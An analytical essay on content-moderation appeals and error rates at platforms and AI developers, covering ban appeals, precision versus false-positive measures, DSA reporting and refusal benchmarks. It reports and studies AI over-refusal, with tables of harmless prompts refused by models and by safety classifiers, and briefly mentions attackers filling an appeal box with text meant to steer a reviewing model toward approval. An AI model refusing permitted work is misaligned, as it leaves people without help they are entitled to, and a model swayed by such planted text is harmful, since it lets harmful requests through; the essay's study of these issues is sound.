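YouTube said its removal decisions became less accurate in the spring, and the share of appeals that succeeded was double what it had been in the winter. But owners of removed videos were barely more likely to appeal, presumably because they didn't know their chances had improved. Appeals restored 1.4 percent of the removed videos, and nobody knows how many permitted videos stayed down because their owners didn't appeal.

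YouTube said it over-enforced "out of an abundance of caution", so many of these removals were made as a safety margin. Appeals would not normally correct such removals, but at YouTube they did. YouTube had removed more videos because human reviewers were absent, and an appeal sent the video to a reviewer, who could watch it and see whether it broke the rules. The software could not do this reliably.

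Someone reviewing the biology questions that Anthropic's classifier blocks would often be in a worse position, because a student and an attacker can send the same words. So whether an appeal can correct a safety margin seems to depend on whether the second reviewer can learn something the first system couldn't.

YouTube also limited the damage from its mistakes by no longer issuing strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. An AI developer could do something similar with little effort by not counting unreviewed classifier blocks towards an account ban.

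### Content ID and the cost of silence

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares uploads with a library of protected works and makes claims on behalf of the rights holders. An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes to the claimant rather than to YouTube. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request removal of the video, and that the claim otherwise expires.

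Uploaders who dispute a Content ID claim on YouTube usually win, even though their opponent, the claimant, judges the dispute. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders won over 65 percent of disputes that year, typically because the claimant gave up or missed the deadline. Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reports that uploaders again won most disputes in 2025, a record year for claims.

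The 30-day rule seems to matter a great deal here, because the uploader wins unless the claimant cares enough about the claim to defend it. In most appeals, the post stays down until a reviewer gets to it, so delay favours the company. An AI developer could adopt a similar deadline for lower-stakes penalties, such as a temporary restriction on an account that a classifier flagged for spam, but it could hardly release a blocked answer about pathogens because its reviewers missed a deadline.

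Uploaders rarely use the procedure. In 2024, they disputed 0.54 percent of automated claims and 1.13 percent of claims made by hand. Content ID makes so many claims that even the lower rate came to about 12 million disputes.

### Noise in the channel

People also use appeals channels to send messages that are not appeals. In late 2025 Tumblr, the blogging site owned by Automattic, received 153 appeals from people who had reported content. It approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest any earlier decision. Some people, for instance, had used the appeal form to report something new. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows a similar pattern in the first half of the year, with 159 appeals classed as invalid, two rejected and none approved.

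Appeals from users whose own posts or accounts Tumblr had restricted were much more useful, since someone who has just lost a blog knows which decision to complain about. Tumblr approved 3,488 of these appeals and rejected 3,935, and another 865 were duplicates.

Some platforms punish people who appeal without good grounds. The DSA allows them to suspend users who keep filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube made 1.52 million of them, a large number given that it received 7.0 million complaints. YouTube may have received many unfounded complaints, or it may be too quick to label complaints unfounded, and its low reversal rate is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI also warns that it may act against users who misuse its complaints process.

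### Asking appellants to do more

A gentler way to reduce noise is to make appealing take some effort. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AppealMod* on r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million users and volunteer moderators. From April to August 2022, 880 banned users asked the moderators to let them back in. The researchers randomly assigned 438 of them to the ordinary process, in which moderators saw every message immediately. A bot asked the other 442 to fill in a form, and moderators saw a user's messages only after that user had completed it.

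The form asked users to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the rule in their own words, explain what they had done and say what they would do differently. It also asked which of five comments the community should allow. Users who completed the form took a median of just under five minutes.

| | Ordinary process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
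| Share of those that got a reply | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Requiring users to spend five minutes on a form reduced the number of appeals moderators had to review by 70 percent, yet they granted nearly as many. The users who gave up mostly had poor chances of success. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained a classifier on 6,543 older appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form. Of those whose first message was abusive, 9 percent finished it, compared with 33 percent of the rest.

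This is good evidence that a little friction can save a lot of work. It's weaker evidence that friction doesn't reduce the number of successful appeals. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but an experiment of this size also couldn't rule out the loss of a third of the successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues point out that the form was only in English, which may have put off people who find it harder to write in English.

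The result is also hard to apply to wrongful decisions because the form is written for people who did something wrong. Moderators used it partly to judge whether users understood the rules and would follow them in future, so in many of the successful appeals they were probably forgiving a real violation. "What would you do differently?" is a bad question for someone banned by mistake. A form for a wrongly blocked biologist should ask what their question was for and what the classifier might have misread.

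In 4 of the 88 cases in the researchers' pilot, a software bug had left the reason out of the ban message. Of the 34 people who completed the pilot form, 11 said they didn't know why they had lost access, although the reason was in the message. The final version of the form therefore made users copy out the reason.

### Whether a hearing is enough

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment in which none of the forms of appeal they tested improved people's views of an automated moderation decision. Compared with participants who had no appeal, those who had one did not find the decision fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, and did not feel more in control.

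Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing a participant wrote could change the outcome, which was always unfavourable. The experiment therefore shows that people don't much value a hearing they are bound to lose, but not how someone feels after getting a 20-year-old account back.

Many participants wrote arguments about their own case, but others questioned the goal of moderation, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. An internal reviewer can act only on complaints about individual cases. In *Contestability for content moderation* (2021), people from communities with a history of moderation problems designed their own appeals systems in workshops. They wanted better communication, more compassion and some representation in the process.

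Some recent complaints about Meta concern appeals that seem to have received little review. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta disabled in September 2026. Ault appealed, and within minutes Meta closed the case and barred any further appeal. Meta's only explanation in the notice was that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Ault then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that was supposed to include enhanced support, but she reached a chatbot, which closed the ticket.

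Nobody outside Meta knows why it disabled the accounts, so the ban may or may not have been wrongful. The reports also don't establish that software alone decided the appeal, though a human reviewer would have had to work very quickly. SmarterArticles also describes an Australian beautician, Madison Archer, whose business account Meta disabled in 2025 over a video with her daughter. Meta rejected her appeal, then restored the account and apologised after ABC News got in touch. That case reflects worse on Meta because it decided the appeal wrongly, and a journalist's inquiry was enough to get the decision corrected.

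Interviews in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* suggest that such failures affect some groups more than others. Transgender users and sex workers who had lost accounts described serious barriers to recovering them and found the process opaque and unjust. Because the interviewees had all lost accounts, the interviews don't show how common the failures are.

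### Bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers do hear appeals against account bans. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form for the company's Safeguards team, but sets no deadline for a reply.

Anthropic also publishes how these appeals turn out. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million. The last two columns below follow from the company's rounded counts:

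| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

(The reversal rates are approximate. Anthropic counts the appeals it received, and some of those may still have been waiting for a decision when the period ended.)

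Until the end of 2025, about one in thirty appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. Then, in half a year, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about twenty-five-fold. As at YouTube in 2020, the number of decisions and the reversal rate rose sharply while the appeal rate stayed about the same. The published figures don show why more appeals succeeded. The natural reading is that Anthropic started banning people less accurately, but it may also have reviewed appeals more carefully, or made one large mistake that it then corrected in bulk.

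The counts may not even cover the same kinds of ban. Anthropic (2025) described enforcement in early 2025 against users who broke its Usage Policy. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on which countries it serves. Someone who opened an account from an unsupported country has little to gain from an appeal, and a person running thousands of fake accounts won't appeal thousands of bans. For reasons like these, the gap between Anthropic's 3 percent and the platforms' 39 percent doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer errors.

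OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision based on what the user adds, whereas Article 20 requires a platform to decide the complaint and explain the result. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives counts of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not appear to publish a count of bans or appeals.

On July 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended a large number of accounts in a single event, which gives some evidence of how its appeals process copes under strain. OpenAI later listed the problem as resolved in its status updates, but in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's forum, users complained that they were still locked out. Someone replied that this was frustrating, especially for a person whose appeal OpenAI had processed before the wider fix, and that accounts still suspended probably needed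 individual review. If early appeals did leave some users out of the wider fix, those users were worse off for having appealed promptly.

### After a single refusal

Neither company's appeal procedure covers individual refusals, so the user can only retry, reword the request, accept a weaker model's answer or press the feedback button. Some developers let certain professionals apply for looser safeguards, but approval affects only their future requests.

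How well a retry works depends on what blocked the request. A model usually generates text with some randomness, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked message unchanged will probably fail again. Rewording can help, but then the company never learns that the original wording was harmless. Repeated attempts can also look like probing and may trigger the extra checks that OpenAI applies after a series of risky-looking requests.

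Feedback has the opposite weakness. The developer learns about the mistake if somebody reads the message, but the user gains nothing, which must discourage people from sending it. When YouTube removes a video, only about 3 percent of uploaders appeal, even though they may get it back. A nurse in the middle of a shift has less reason to press a feedback button, because doing so would be a favour to the developer.

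Developers have understandable reasons for not having built anything better. Human review is expensive, is usually too slow for a conversation, and requires a stranger to read something the user thought was private. On Facebook, by contrast, reviewers usually look at something the user chose to show other people.

### A second look by a stronger model

A model could do the reviewing instead. Suppose a classifier blocks the nurse's question, and the nurse presses a "Review this" button on the notice and adds a line of explanation. A slower and more capable model then receives the question, the explanation, the developer's written policy, and everything else the classifier read, including stored memory and files. It judges whether the policy permits an answer, and can uphold the block, release the question to the original model, or pass a difficult case to a person. The review might take a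 minute.

The classifier has to check every request, so it must be small and fast. The reviewing model would see only the blocked requests, so it could use far more computing power on each. It could identify a "hello!" message as harmless and a stored file about pathogens as the trigger. It would also have new information from the user, as the marketplace's reviewer did with the missing certificate.

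Attackers would ask for reviews too. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 blocked requests, 9,000 are harmless and 1,000 are harmful, and a reviewing model judges nine out of ten correctly in each group. If 3 percent of the harmless users appeal, as at YouTube and Anthropic, the model releases 243 of their 270 requests. Attackers have more reason to persist. If half of them appeal, the model wrongly releases 50 of their 500 requests. About one in six released requests would then be harmful, compared with one in ten of all blocked requests.

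The developer could instead review every block without waiting for an appeal. On the same assumptions, the model would release 8,100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, so only about one released request in eighty would be harmful. This is far better for ordinary users, who wouldn't need to know that they can appeal. But the review would then be a second classifier, working without the user's explanation, and it would release twice as many harmful requests in total as reviewing only appeals. A developer that fears a single disastrous answer about pathogens will care about that total and very little about the ratio.

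The numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. A reviewing model from the same developer may share the classifier's blind spots and so uphold many of the same mistakes. The explanation is also hard to rely on, because anyone can claim to be a nurse, and an attacker can fill the box with text designed to steer the model towards approval. The developer could catch some of these problems by limiting reviews per account and having people check a sample of the results.

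Automatically reviewing every block, with an appeal button for users who still disagree, seems worth trying where wrongly releasing an answer would do moderate harm, as with routine security work or political satire. For the most dangerous biology questions, the reviewing model would need to be so strict that it would rarely release anything. The nurse's question about a painkiller probably belongs in the first group, since any hospital's reference books list the toxic dose of a common drug.

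## What reversal rates and error rates measure

In late 2025, large platforms reversed 39 percent of the appealed decisions whose outcomes they disclosed, while Anthropic overturned about 3 percent of the bans that users appealed. A reversal rate is not a direct measure of how often a company gets things wrong, because it covers only the decisions that people appealed, which may be very different from the rest, and it depends on how good the reviewers are. Maynard, who compiled the platforms' figures, calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate".

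### Who appeals

Five quantities determine the reversal rate. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong. Let a be the chance that a wrongly treated user appeals, and b the chance that a correctly treated user does. Let s be the chance that a review reverses a wrong decision, and f the chance that it reverses a correct one.

Of all decisions, a share e·a are wrong and go to appeal, and a share (1 − e)·b are right and go to appeal. Reviewers reverse a fraction s of the wrong decisions they see and a fraction f of the right ones. Dividing reversals by appeals gives:

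Reversal rate = (e·a·s + (1 − e)·b·f) / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5 percent of them wrongly, and its reviewers never make a mistake (s = 1 and f = 0). Then 50,000 removals are wrong and 950,000 are right. In both columns below, 2 percent of the rightly treated users appeal. The columns differ only in how many of the wrongly treated users do:

| | 20% of wrongly treated users appeal | 2% of wrongly treated users appeal |
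|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong removals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against right removals | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Reversal rate | 34.5% | 5% |
| Wrong removals that stay in place | 40,000 | 49,000 |

The platform makes the same 50,000 mistakes in both columns, but in the left column it corrects ten times as many of them and its reversal rate is about seven times higher. So a high reversal rate may just mean that the people with good cases are the ones who appeal.

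In the right-hand column the reversal rate equals the error rate, because both groups are equally likely to appeal and the reviewers are perfect. Neither assumption is safe. People often know whether they broke a rule, which should make a larger than b. But a user who never received notice can't appeal, and someone who struggles with the language of the form may give up. If a platform makes most of its mistakes on posts by people who rarely appeal, its reversal rate will reflect few of them.

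Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* discusses a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly blocking more posts, which seems the most likely explanation. But we can't work out how many more from the successful appeals, because people differ so much in how readily they appeal. More careful reviewers could also have caused part of the rise in successful appeals.

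### Strict and lenient reviewers

The effect of the reviewers is easy to see if we keep the appeal rates at 20 and 2 percent and change the rest:

| Removals that are wrong (e) | Wrong removals reversed on review (s) | Right removals reversed on review (f) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 34.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 20.7% |
| 5% | 27% | 0% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 30% | 36.4% |

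A reversal rate of about 9 percent could come from a platform that rarely errs and has excellent reviewers, or from one that errs five times as often and whose reviewers miss nearly three-quarters of the mistakes that reach them. YouTube's rate of 9.6 percent in late 2025 is compatible with either. In the bottom row, lenient reviewers make a fairly accurate platform look worse than a sloppy one.

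This also makes trends hard to interpret. When Anthropic's reversal rate for bans rose from about 3 percent to over 10 percent in 2026, any of the five quantities could have changed.

We can estimate a minimum error rate by dividing successful appeals by all decisions instead of by appeals, as long as reviewers rarely reverse correct decisions. In the example with 34.5 percent, reviewers reversed 10,000 of a million removals, so at least 1 percent of removals were wrong. The true figure in that example is 5 percent.

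### Two rates for the same false positives

Even a company that knew about every mistake would have to choose a denominator for its error rate, and that choice can make the same classifier look excellent or terrible.

Suppose an AI assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its safety classifier catches 950 of those and wrongly stops 0.5 percent of the other 999,000:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
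|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, here 0.5 percent. The wrongful share of blocks is the share of blocked requests that were harmless, here 4,995 out of 5,945, or 84 percent. The second figure is much higher because harmless requests are so common that the 0.5 percent blocked by mistake outnumber all the harmful requests.

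If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would catch 95,000 of them and wrongly block 4,500 harmless ones. The wrongful share of blocks would fall to 4.5 percent even though the classifier had not improved. A platform full of spam can therefore report a much lower wrongful share than an AI developer whose users are nearly all honest.

The false-positive rate can mislead too, because mistakes aren't spread evenly across users. If 10,000 of the harmless requests came from biologists and 4,000 of the 4,995 false positives were among them, the classifier would block 40 percent of the biologists' harmless requests. The developer could still truthfully report an overall false-positive rate of 0.5 percent.

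Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least useful figure here. This classifier is 99.5 percent accurate, but one that blocked nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6 percent of which people had labelled toxic. The filter was nearly 95 percent accurate, but it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments, and about four in ten of the comments it removed were harmless. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting two other figures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed items that were forbidden, so the wrongful share of blocks is 100 percent minus precision. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the system caught.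 The keyword filter had a precision of 58 percent and a recall of 33 percent.

### Checking a random sample

A company can measure its mistakes without relying on appeals by drawing a random sample of its decisions and having people judge them again. Every blocked item then has the same chance of being checked, whether or not its owner complained. The reviewers should be independent of the team that runs the classifier, and they shouldn't see the original decision. Including some items the system allowed would keep them from assuming that everything they see was blocked.

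The sample can be small. Suppose a company expects about 10 percent of its blocks to be wrongful and wants to know the share to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m², where p is the expected share and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.10 and m = 0.01, the company needs about 3,460 items. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about three weeks. The total number of blocks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,460 items would be enough for a million blocks or a hundred million. Equally precise estimates for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require about 83,000 items in total.

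Sampling blocked items can't reveal what the system missed. In the example above, only 50 of the 994,055 allowed requests were harmful, so a random sample of 3,460 allowed requests would most likely contain no harmful ones. Wei and colleagues suggest using a second classifier to group the allowed items by how suspicious they look. People then label a random sample from each group, and the company weights the results by group size. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide every label. In a test on six Reddit communities, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15 to 42 percent.

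AI developers could audit blocked requests in the same way, though this raises the same privacy problem as human review of appeals.

### When reviewers disagree

A random sample gives a clear error rate only if reviewers can agree on what counts as a mistake. In 2019 a group of outside experts advised Facebook to publish accuracy rates and, separately, reversal rates. In *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), Facebook accepted the suggestion about reversal rates but hesitated over accuracy rates, because reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules. Davy calls the response non-committal and notes that the company already used such measures internally.

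Facebook's argument has some merit, but it better supports publishing how often reviewers disagree than publishing nothing. Suppose two reviewers check 3,500 removals. They agree that 3,000 were right and 250 were wrong, and they split on the remaining 250. The wrongful share is 7 percent if all the disputed removals count as right and 14 percent if they all count as wrong. That gap is far larger than the sampling error of about one percentage point, and a bigger sample wouldn't shrink it.

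Meta now publishes estimates of precision based on samples, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. This produces a single figure, with a 95 percent range for sampling error, but the range doesn't show how many cases needed a tiebreaker. (The page's own example of 98 to 99 percent precision describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified as violating". It means correctly.)

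Labels can also shift when a company retrains its reviewers. In late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. If such changes can raise that estimate by about half, they could presumably shift an estimate of wrongful removals too.

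An audit also checks decisions against a standard, which for a platform is normally its own rules. Like an appeal, an audit will therefore miss mistakes that come from a bad rule, such as Meta's old rule on the word "shaheed". A safety margin raises a similar problem for AI developers. Reviewers of blocked biology questions will find few mistakes if they check whether each question fell in the range the developer meant to block, but they may find thousands if they check whether it was harmless.

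### What EU law asks for

Article 15 of the DSA requires online intermediaries, except small companies, to report on their moderation at least once a year. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated means they use (as reprinted by Prighter). Very large platforms must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. The duty to report accuracy doesn't cover human moderators.

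The article doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues warned that companies could choose whichever measure and test data made them look best. They argued that the law's purpose favours precision and recall, since low precision means a platform is suppressing permitted speech and low recall means it is leaving people exposed to illegal content.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required companies since July 2025 to fill in a standard template with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, and to justify their choice of indicator. But it gives no formulas or sampling method. It also requires recall "for automatically removed content", although recall depends on the content that a system failed to remove.

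Platforms published the first reports in the common format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Davy calls the accuracy figures that companies have so far supplied under Article 15 "essentially meaningless". A researcher at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that each platform had interpreted the reporting duties in its own way. The reports often gave moderation decisions, complaints and automated deletions as separate totals with nothing to connect them. Standard templates should help with the differences in format, but two companies can still count different things under the same heading.

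### TikTok's figures

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) announced an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" for the first half of 2025, up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. The announcement doesn't give the rate's numerator or denominator. If the figure is precision, the share of removals that were correct, then about 220,000 of the 27.8 million removals in that period were wrong. If it is accuracy in the literal sense, it also counts all the permitted posts that TikTok correctly left up, and is a poor measure of how often removals were wrong.

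Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, a total that included comments for the first time. Automated systems handled 93.8 percent of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6 percent of those automated decisions as accurate. The wrongful share of automated enforcement decisions is therefore 2.4 percent, or roughly 2.5 million items. The increase from 0.8 percent does not show that TikTok's error rate tripled, because the content had changed and the measure may have changed too.

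By Maynard's count, TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions on appeal in the same six months, nearly three times the number of mistakes implied by the 2.4 percent. The two figures needn't contradict each other, because complaints can also concern account suspensions, reduced reach, decisions by human moderators, or posts that TikTok refused to remove, and lenient reviewers may reverse some decisions that were right. But the gap is large enough that TikTok should explain it. "Confirmed as accurate" could mean anything from a new review of a random sample to the absence of a successful appeal.

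### Meta's figures

Meta has changed denominators several times. It estimated that 10 to 20 percent of its removals in December 2024 were wrongful, excluding its actions against large-scale spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so the estimate implies at least a couple of hundred thousand mistakes daily.

Meta's next claim, that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by March 2025, describes a change in a count and so has no denominator. The same is true of the reduction of more than 75 percent "on a weekly basis" that Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced in August. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the first reduction, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. Social Media Today points out that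 a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes anyway. If a platform cuts its removals from a million to half a million and 15 percent are wrong both times, its mistakes fall by half, from 150,000 to 75,000, though each removal is as likely to be wrong as before.

Meta's changes to its filters should have lowered the wrongful share as well, but the reductions it announced can't show by how much.

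In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. It also reported that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all posts. Both measures describe the same mistakes, but the second sounds much better. It is close to a false-positive rate, because nearly all posts are permitted. On a service with a hundred billion posts, 0.1 percent would still be a hundred million wrongful removals. To its credit, Meta presented the figures together and stated that about one in ten removals was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

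| | Published error figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, December 2024 | 10–20% | Removals, without large spam attacks |
| Meta, by August 2025 | Down by over 75% | None (a count of US mistakes) |
| Meta, July–September 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Removals |
| Meta, July–September 2025 | Under 0.1% | Everything posted |
| Meta, mid-2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | Removals |
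| TikTok, January–June 2025 | 0.8% | Not stated |
| TikTok, July–December 2025 | 2.4% | Automated enforcement decisions |

Meta's wrongful share seems to have fallen since December 2024, but perhaps by much less than 75 percent. The January estimate was rough, and the later ones cover most but not all of Meta's enforcement worldwide. The figures also don't establish that TikTok is more accurate than Meta, because TikTok's 2.4 percent excludes decisions by human moderators and the two companies may treat borderline posts differently.

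### Who checks the figures

All these figures come from the companies themselves. The experts who advised Facebook in 2019 saw its methods and spoke to its engineers, but they had no access to user data and didn't audit the data behind the published numbers. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and considers whether these audits can make the reports more reliable.

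Researchers without inside access can compare a company's disclosures with each other, as in the comparison of TikTok's appeals with its precision. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) applies this approach to Instagram and treats inconsistencies between the platform's reports as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. The method can expose inconsistent figures, but it won't detect a labelling error that a company repeats in all its disclosures.

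To catch that kind of error, an outsider has to see the removed posts and label a sample. The DSA gives auditors and approved researchers a route to internal data, but Davy finds that the first audit reports hardly discuss how to measure whether moderation works.

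## Counting wrongful refusals by assistants

Outsiders can study an assistant's refusals more easily than a platform's removals, because anyone can send an assistant a harmless question and see whether it refuses. Researchers now do this with thousands of questions at a time, developers run similar tests before each release, and a few figures from real use are also public. The results are hard to reconcile. For Claude Opus 5, one test gives a refusal rate of 0.09 percent and another gives 23.6 percent. Both figures are valid, but the tests used different questions and covered different parts of the system.

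### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A refusal benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as "how to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Researchers send each prompt to a model and count the refusals. Since every prompt is supposed to be harmless, the share refused is a false-positive rate for that list.

The widest recent set of baseline rates comes from Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In August 2026, Jordan sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, whose makers had labelled 5,914 of the prompts harmless. Two other models judged each reply, and a refusal counted only if both judges agreed. The table gives the percentage of prompts that four of the models refused in their own words, with a separate column for those that Anthropic's classifier stopped:

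| Test set | Prompts | Opus 5: classifier | Opus 5: model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| PHTest (harmless part) | 2,027 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 |

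The older sets at the top leave little room for improvement. On XSTest, 0.4 percent is a single prompt, so the test can hardly distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. A developer that published only its XSTest score would seem to have solved the problem, even though models still refuse a sixth to nearly half of the prompts in FalseReject.

The newer scores don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal. The makers of the hard sets chose prompts that models tend to refuse, and most people rarely ask such questions. The label "harmless" is also the test maker's opinion, and Anthropic may intend to stop some of the prompts that its classifier stopped.

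Even recognising a refusal takes care. A simple method is to look for stock opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". Across all of Jordan's prompts, this method put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8 percent, while the judges put it at 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. The method undercounted refusals by Opus 5, at 7.0 percent against the judges' 11.5, because that model refuses in a more conversational style. The judges also made mistakes. When one of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, the judges' agreed verdicts matched those labels in 91 percent of cases, and nearly all the mismatches were replies that the judges had wrongly counted as refusals.

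Text benchmarks also miss wrongful refusals of other kinds of input, such as audio. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined harmful-sounding speech with background noise that explained it, such as the sounds of an emergency response. Twelve audio models refused between 17.8 and 66.2 percent of these clips. Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio had two of the lowest rates, at 17.8 and 18.0 percent, but they differed more when Yang and colleagues played the same speech without the background, so that it did sound harmful. The combined scores imply that Qwen2-Audio refused about 83 percent of those clips and MiMo-Audio only about 41 percent, so MiMo-Audio avoided wrongful refusals mostly by refusing less overall.

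### The classifier's share

On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped about 230 of the 1,319 prompts before Opus 5 could answer, and Opus 5 itself refused about 82 more. The classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of these refusals, but most benchmarks would report only the combined rate of 23.6 percent, which readers would naturally blame on the model.

To correct these mistakes, a developer has to know whether the model or the classifier made them. If Anthropic retrained Opus 5 until it refused none of these prompts, the total would fall only from 23.6 to 17.4 percent. If it switched off the classifier instead, up to 230 more prompts would reach the model. The model refused 7.5 percent of the prompts that reached it. At that rate it would refuse about 17 of the 230, and probably more, since the blocked prompts are likely to be the more alarming ones.

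Classifier blocks and the model's own refusals also need different repairs. A developer can collect the classifier's blocks under one category code, look for a pattern, and retrain that small model or move its threshold. The model's own refusals have no code, so somebody has to find them by reading replies, and retraining a large model to stop one kind of refusal may change how it behaves elsewhere. On appeal, a reviewer who overturns a classifier block only lets the question through to the model, which may then decline it.

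The classifier's block rates did not distinguish the harmful test set from the harmless one. It blocked 17.4 percent of OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3 percent of StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts that really are harmful. This matters less because the classifiers presumably cover only a few subjects and leave the rest to the model, which refused another 80.8 percent of StrongREJECT.

Across all 7,664 prompts, classifiers stopped 794 requests to Opus 5 and 146 to GPT-5.6 sol, but none to Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

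Jordan also sent the refused harmless prompts again, four times each. About one in ten of those that Opus 5 had refused were then answered on some tries and refused on others. For GPT-5.6 sol it was about one in fifty, though that figure depends heavily on how replies that the judges disagreed about are counted. Pressing "retry" after a model's own refusal therefore works occasionally, but the model usually refuses again.

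### What Anthropic's own tests leave out

The rate of 0.09 percent for Opus 5 comes from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. For that card, Anthropic tested its models on benign prompts about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and counted how often each model declined to engage. It ran the test once on the bare model and once with the system prompt used on Claude.ai, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation:

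| Model | Refused, bare model | Refused, with Claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

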